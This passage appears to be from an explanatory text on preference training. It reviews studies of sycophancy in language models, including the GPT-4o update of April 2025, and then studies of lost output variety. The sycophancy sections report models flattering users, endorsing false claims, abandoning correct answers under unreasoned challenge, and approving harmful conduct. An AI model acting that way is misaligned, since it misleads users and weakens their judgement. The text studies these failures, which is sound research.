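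Some defenders of preference data make a narrower claim. The RLHF Book lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* calls preferences an imperfect way to formulate the problem, but one people turn to when there is no right answer, as in deciding which of two poems is better. In Coyne's evidence role, annotators could also help establish what a standard requires, if they are asked which answer a good adviser would give.

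Agreed standards do not remove the need to combine opinions, because the people who negotiate them will disagree too. Halpern and colleagues note that even written principles come from such aggregation, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict. But people can give reasons for a rule, and others can read and challenge it. The weights a Borda count gives to different people's wishes are much harder to dispute, since few of the people affected know that a vote took place.

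## Why preference-trained models agree too readily with users

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view, or to flatter the user, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. RLHF is an obvious possible cause, since it trains models on what people like, and people often like being agreed with. But a model should confirm correct claims and respect genuine preferences, so a test has to establish whether the user was right before counting agreement as sycophancy.

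A model can agree too readily by endorsing a false claim, by giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, or by approving of something the user should not have done. The last of these is the hardest to measure because there is no answer key. A model can even flatter users while contradicting them, as when a user says they probably did something wrong and the model replies that they did what was right for them (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*).

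### Early tests

In 2022, Perez and others at Anthropic gave models a short description of a user and their opinions, then a multiple-choice question on a subject such as politics or philosophy. Large models strongly favoured the answer that matched the user's views. The rate was similar for models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, including pretrained models with none. Perez and others suggested that models learn the pattern from web discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

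By contrast, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 sided with the user 56.7% of the time on one of the same sets of questions, where guessing would give 50%, and OpenAI's larger base models did so no more often than its smaller ones. Two of the company's fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did tend to side with the user. How often a base model sides with the user therefore probably depends on its pretraining text and the wording of the prompt.

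In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on tasks closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice questions. The assistants' comments on arguments, poems and mathematics solutions were kinder if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and harsher if the user claimed to dislike it. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes. One discussed a poem by John Donne as the work of Sylvia Plath because the user had said so, although it named Donne when asked directly.

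A user's doubt alone could change a model's answer. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user asked whether it was sure, it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after a challenge of this kind. Models should reconsider when a user offers a reason, but these users offered none. The assistants sometimes changed even answers they had rated as highly certain.

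### What people reward in comparisons

The developers of all five assistants had used human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then predicted the annotators' choices from these features:

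P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much its feature counts when the other features are equal. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Raters were more likely to prefer truthful answers, but also answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Matching the user was consistently among the strongest features, though its exact rank depended on the method of analysis.

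Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether a reward model scores truth above agreement. For 266 misconceptions, they generated persuasive answers that endorsed the user's mistake and answers that corrected it and explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2 usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the endorsement scored higher 95% of the time.

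Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging answers addressed to someone else and could not look anything up, so their errors may come less from a liking for agreement than from difficulty spotting convincing falsehoods, the weakness Wen and colleagues studied.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement in three public datasets. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. Each margin in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

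| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compared the answers | Crowd workers in the role of user | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
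| Margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people prefer agreement much more strongly when a factual claim is correct than when a moral claim is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people do not reward flattery in every case. Chatbot Arena users, however, strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. A reward model trained on a dataset full of correct claims may also learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

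### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A weak preference in the data can have a large effect on the trained model, no effect, or the opposite effect. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers endorsed users' wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes, and its comments on their writing became more biased.

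Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what decides the direction. They start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) / Z. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. The average of A over the trained policy's answers is the rate of agreement, and it equals the average of A · exp(r/β) / Z over the reference model's answers. Subtracting the reference model's own rate leaves

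change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(r/β) than correcting ones, and in that case training increases agreement. If p is the reference model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers, the formula becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one. At β = 0.5, the probabilities of agreeing answers grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to those of correcting answers. The new rate of agreement is 0.2 × 7.4 / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8), or about 65%. The table gives the result for other starting rates and strengths of optimisation, with the same 1-point gap.

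| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 53% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little agreement to amplify in a model that almost never endorses false claims. A reference model that answers accurately even when the user is wrong therefore gives some protection, though strong optimisation can overcome it.

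Even a slight preference for agreement among annotators can make a model agree with users more often. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. If every one of these pairs had compared an answer that agreed with the user to one that corrected them, the implied gap in scores would be log(35.5/24.9), or 0.35. That gap would raise agreement from 20% to 34% at β = 0.5 and to 51% at β = 0.25. The real effect could be much smaller, because the user was right in many of the pairs.

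Under weak optimisation, whether a model comes to agree more often depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, but under strong optimisation a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time before training. All its agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten of its correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so under weak optimisation (β = 10) agreement rises slightly, to 20.6%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), the few excellent corrections receive most of the probability and agreement falls to 4%. Strong optimisation can also increase agreement when correcting answers have the higher average, if a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well.

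The gap in average scores between agreeing and correcting answers comes from comparisons that pair one of each, because comparing two answers of the same kind cannot show which kind people prefer. Shapira and colleagues measure bias as the average of log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the chance that people prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. This average equals the gap in scores when the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices exactly.

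Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against corrections and still receive a slightly lower reward on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward advantage, measured in log-odds of winning, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.1.

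The bias is also toward whatever view the user expresses, rather than toward a particular opinion. Annotators could prefer answers that agree with a user who calls climate change a hoax, and also answers that agree with one who exaggerates its effects, so balancing a dataset between political sides would not remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person is likely to share the misconception expressed in the prompt. They have not tested this.

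They did test the rest of the argument, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. The user suggested a wrong answer in some prompts and challenged the model's first answer in others. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

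The team then divided the prompts by which group scored higher and selected the best of N answers from an instruction-tuned model. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO training than before. The 64 agreeing answers were written on instruction, so the figure of 30% to 40% describes the reward models, not how often an assistant would agree with a false claim.

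### A penalty for agreement

The same analysis leads to a correction. The developer subtracts an amount λ from the score of every answer that endorses a false claim, where

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with a gap of 1 and β = 0.5, λ is 0.5 × log(e²), or 1, which cancels the gap and brings agreement back from 65% to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the corrected policy stays closest to the ordinary result of RLHF. It does nothing about the 20% of agreement that was there before training.

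Applying the penalty requires a detector that can identify false claims by users and answers that endorse them. Users often imply a claim without stating it, and an answer can support a false claim by omitting the evidence against it. Neutral answers are also hard to distinguish from mild endorsements. The policy will learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, as it does a reward model's, for instance by agreeing in ways the detector misses.

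Shapira and colleagues cite work by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Nobody has yet trained a model with the minimal penalty and checked whether it preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty. Such a test would have to look for side effects, since Lamparth and colleagues found that penalizing length made a model more overconfident.

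Other remedies change the feedback. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining judgements from more people, helping annotators, and fine-tuning on synthetic examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often the agreeing answer is preferred when the user is wrong, and reweighting the data accordingly. Quan Cheng's *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper without experiments, argues for asking annotators what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. This might direct their attention to errors, but it would not help them find errors they lack the knowledge to recognise.

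Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which might avoid annotators' biases. But an AI judge with written instructions can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that they expected to make an AI judge favour agreement. Claude Opus then wrote scoring instructions for each value, using a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. For social harmony, it instructed the judge to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

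The team used reinforcement learning to train some Llama 3.2 3B models on scores from judges that followed these instructions, and others on scores from judges told to favour each value's opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained for the opposites. The difference was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. Because the team had picked values likely to cause trouble, this is evidence that the mechanism exists, but not of how common it is. When the team chose 20 values at random, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately more often than their opposites in some cases and less often in others.

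### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product followed a change in the reward. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

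OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including changes to the use of memory and more recent data. It had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

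Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

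The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user data are favourable. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. A trial with real users could not have been an independent check, because its users were likely to reward the same agreeable answers as the users whose ratings had shaped the model.

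The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since the people who rated the answers had usually written the prompts. It does not confirm the conjecture, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI also said that another part of the reward had been holding sycophancy back, which complicates the case against RLHF.

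### Approval of users' conduct

ChatGPT's users had judged the flattering model favourably in a trial, and Cheng and colleagues investigated whether people generally prefer such models. They first compared people with 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The team collected 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as deception or self-harm.

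Cheng and colleagues' main finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They do not say whether this means per cent or percentage points, but their figures fit percentage points. On the advice requests, people approved in 39% of cases and the models averaged 48 points higher, at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the models approved in 51% of cases, and the human baseline was zero because the team had chosen posts that readers condemned. The models approved of 47% of the harmful actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49.

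These rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such answers to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Most of the remaining answers avoided a verdict, so the rates do not mean that the models endorsed nearly half of all harmful actions.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be wrong, then read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. All ratings below use a scale from 1 to 7.

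| Effect of the approving answers | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a disapproving answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one. A warm, human tone did not change the effect on people's judgements. Participants trusted the answer less when told it came from an AI system, but it influenced them just as much.

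Participants nevertheless rated the approving answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and they were 13% more likely to say they would return to the approving model. If developers use such ratings as a reward, training will reinforce the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The results therefore do not separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval. The experiments measured intentions after a single conversation, and norms about blame and apology may differ outside the United States.

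### Agreement in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, though not the flagship models of late 2026. They wrote 3,298 messages that invite agreement with a questionable claim through tactics such as flattery, hostility or appeals to authority, and labelled each claim in advance. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

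Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. The average rate was higher when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34.2%) than when they seemed open to it (14.0%).

Information about the user also increased agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the user's profile from the message, the profile added only 3.9 points. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

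The profiles and messages were artificial, and the team designed the messages to provoke agreement, so the rates do not measure how often ordinary users receive such answers. The comparison between conditions is more informative because it shows that a developer can make a finished model more sycophantic without further training.

### Preference training among other causes

Some models are sycophantic before RLHF. Perez et al. found sycophancy in Anthropic's pretrained models, and Sharma et al. found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning may also contribute, especially when the example answers come from an assistant that is already too agreeable.

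Preference training can then increase a model's tendency to agree with users. The strongest evidence is that Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N test matched their theory, with the same procedure raising or lowering agreement with users depending on the reward. Their comparison of a model before and after PPO also supports this, but it covers only one pair. Corrections scored higher on most of their prompts, so preference training can also reduce sycophancy. The effect of the training depends on what annotators see, what they know and whose claims they are judging.

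A developer could measure that effect directly by training two copies of the same supervised model, one on the original comparisons and one on a version reweighted so that responses agreeing with false claims are preferred no more often than responses correcting them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels in their three datasets but did not train models on them. Without such an experiment, nobody can say what share of an assistant's sycophancy comes from its preference data.

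Sycophancy varied widely among the 14 models, which suggests that it is not an unavoidable result of training on preferences. Some models from developers that use human feedback almost never agreed inappropriately, even when messages were written to elicit such agreement. The models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but developers choose which feedback to reward, what personality to aim for and how much to tell a model about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer made some of them less accurate and more sycophantic.

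Developers' choices about sycophancy are partly commercial. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce it while users prefer and return to models that approve of them, and they call for behavioural audits before release. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, so a company can act against favourable ratings once the problem is obvious. Companies could more easily leave milder flattery in place if users enjoy it and nobody reports it.

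## Loss of variety in model outputs

Training can also make a model repeat itself across answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a model for short stories beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three of the stories they print, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. An annotator might prefer any one of these stories to another answer, but an annotator who sees only two answers at a time cannot know that other users will get the same plot.

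Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse". The second term refers to the mode, the most probable value of a distribution. The loss affects people who want ideas, fiction or a range of views, researchers who use models to imitate survey respondents, and developers who use them to write training data.

### How to measure variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) distinguish variety within a prompt from variety across prompts. To measure variety within a prompt, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored how varied each set was, and averaged the scores. To measure variety across prompts, they took one answer to each prompt and scored how varied those answers were as a set. A model that writes everything in one style will have little variety across prompts, even though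 the subjects differ.

The score for variety depends on whether it measures differences in wording, meaning or logic. The wording measure counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens and corrects for length. The meaning measure converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and subtracts the average similarity between answers from 1. The logic measure uses a classifier to count how often statements from different answers contradict or imply one another.

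Some studies convert variety into an effective number of answers. If the answers fall into types with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, two random answers belong to the same type with probability

C = p₁² + p₂² + …

The effective number is 1/C, the number of equally common types that would give the same chance C of a match. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give C = 0.38 and an effective number of 2.6. The Vendi score is a similar measure for texts that are never quite identical. It uses the similarities between embeddings and ranges from 1, when all the answers mean the same, to the total number of answers, when they have nothing in common.

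### Early reports and the attribution to RLHF

Alignment researchers took up the subject after *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post that Janus wrote while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. It described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave much more confident and repetitive answers than its base model. In the original title, Janus attributed this to RLHF.

Janus later learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the company had used another method on the same human feedback data. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that this method fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It reports that the collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied outputs than base models. People's ratings still determined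 which samples text-davinci-002 learned from, but OpenAI did not use a reward model or reinforcement learning to train it.

In a more controlled comparison, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained a copy further with PPO against a reward model. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. The difference was small when they compared summaries of different posts. On the measure of logical variety, the two models did not differ meaningfully in either case.

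The team also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model. These summaries were at least as varied across prompts as ordinary ones on the measures of wording and meaning. The reward model alone therefore cannot explain the narrowing across prompts, so the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, do not work well on long answers. GPT-4 judged the RLHF models' answers to be better than those of models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, including on unfamiliar kinds of input.

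### How preference training narrows the choice

The RLHF objective can reduce variety even when the preferences are sound. Its exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), so small differences in score become large differences in probability. If two poems are equally good but the reward model scores one half a point higher, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that poem over the other by e⁵, or about 148. In the same way, a modest majority preference among raters can lead the model to give the preferred answer almost every time.

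The KL penalty offers limited protection against this loss. It preserves the original odds between two answers only if their scores are equal, and even then an answer that was rare before training stays rare. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work by GX-Chen and others showing that common combinations of reward and penalty have solutions that concentrate probability on few answers, whichever direction of the KL divergence is used. Collecting more comparisons would not change those solutions.

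The exact solution implies that a heavier penalty should keep the policy closer to the varied reference model. But when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, outputs for the same prompt became even less varied. The exact solution therefore cannot fully explain the loss of variety, and something in the training process probably contributes to it.

Zhang and colleagues add a cause that lies in the preferences themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If annotators share this tendency, which the team calls typicality bias, they will favour conventional answers over unusual ones of equal quality. The team uses the base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and writes the learned reward as

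r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Dividing the second term by β and exponentiating it gives π_ref raised to the power α/β. The exact solution multiplies this by π_ref again, so the trained policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

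Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor differs. The table shows what happens to three equally good answers when α is 0.5.

| | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Most typical answer | 50% | 58% | 66% | 95% |
| Second answer | 30% | 27% | 24% | 4% |
| Least typical answer | 20% | 15% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Effective number of answers | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

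Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability, and the fitted value of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

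The direction of the effect is clear, but part of α could reflect real quality, because equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may also be more probable. The team measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the fitted values do not directly give the exponent for a long text.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

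Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage of training, so outside researchers can see where variety disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, using the same sampling settings for every version. For versions that reason before answering, they measured only the final answer.

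The versions come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. Think and Instruct both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
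|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and little more after that. Its fine-tuning examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it learned to imitate a narrow range of answers. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model but used examples from more sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. DPO then removed much of what Instruct had recovered. DPO can hardly reduce variety further once a model has little left, which may be why it had a much larger effect on Instruct than on Think.

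The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning data. The Instruct line also had different preference pairs, and retraining a collapsed model may restore some variety regardless of the examples used. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that the data and where the collapse occurs vary together.

The effective number of answers, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On creative writing prompts, Think's score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so someone who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that training had made the stories more diverse.

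Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those does not make a model less useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only, on tasks that a program can check. The removal of wrong answers accounted for over 90% of the loss on the programming problems in HumanEval, 62% on those in MBPP, 36% to 43% in mathematics, and only 17% on IFEval, which tests precise instructions. Even on HumanEval, a measure of program structure indicated that Think's correct solutions were very similar.

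The narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of majority voting, a common practice in which developers draw several answers to a problem and keep the most common one. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt. But the gains also differed between two models that were both about 49% accurate on algebra problems. The model with more varied correct answers gained 15 points, and the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

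### Preference training as one cause among several

Other models also lose variety at several stages. Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems at different stages of its training. Its variety score was 45.4% as a base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came before preference training, the stage their theory is about, although DPO nearly halved the remaining score.

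The supervised stage can teach a model very specific habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who found that one open model kept writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse because of 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Like opinions, such habits can pass to a new model from the older models that wrote its training examples.

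Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that fine-tuning a model on more examples, or fitting them more closely, also made its stories less varied. They argue that this happens because ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond well and which subjects to write about at the same time. If the examples cover few subjects, a model that learns them thoroughly will also write about few subjects.

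This would explain why, in a study by Springer and colleagues, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. The team asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model then labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name. An earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, had reported the same trend. The trend mostly persisted when the team used prompts designed to produce variety, though for Llama, variety stayed about the same across model sizes when the model wrote several stories in one reply.

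Preference training removed nearly a quarter of the base model's variety in Olmo 3 Instruct, and some loss of this kind is expected from its objective. But a developer who replaced DPO and kept the same narrow fine-tuning data would probably still get a repetitive model.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A model that produces repetitive outputs may still contain information about the alternatives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) prompted GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it to exclude 42, it returned 37 in 52% of cases. They also instructed it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

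Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, could not fix this loss of variety. On some tasks the model preferred its top answer so strongly that restoring a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's limit is 2. Guiding the model through a sampling procedure did not help either, because the model had to pick the initial random number itself.

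Jang and colleagues measured the error using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Answering A every time in the example gives a distance of 0.30. On five such tasks, instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models had average distances of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54, while their base models were all close to 0.20. The Mistral model had no RLHF stage, so the increase can occur without RLHF. In another open model, OLMo 2, the distance rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

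Loss of variety undermines a popular research method in which a model plays many survey respondents, one at a time. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked it 100 questions from OpinionQA. They repeated a smaller set 50 times, and 57% of the person-question pairs produced the same answer every time. The simulated responses were an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When the researchers instead asked for the distribution of opinion in a single request, the distance fell to 0.22.

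A model that always gives one answer may therefore retain what it learned about the others. However, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predict people less well, and they could not attribute this decline to reduced variety alone, which suggests that some knowledge has degraded too.

### Similar answers from different companies

Users could work around one model's habits by consulting several models, provided that the models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model and compared the answers' embeddings. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a range of phone cases with phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen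 models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted answers from 25 models and saw a large group that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label each comparison. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%; sculptors and pickpockets were both more common than weavers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The answers were therefore even more concentrated on one idea than the two groups in the plot suggest, although many rarer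 ideas also appeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that a similarity of 0.8 should not be judged against the 0.1 or so typical of answers to unrelated requests, because any two metaphors about time share a subject and a format. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the unrelated answers are only a reference for the scale.

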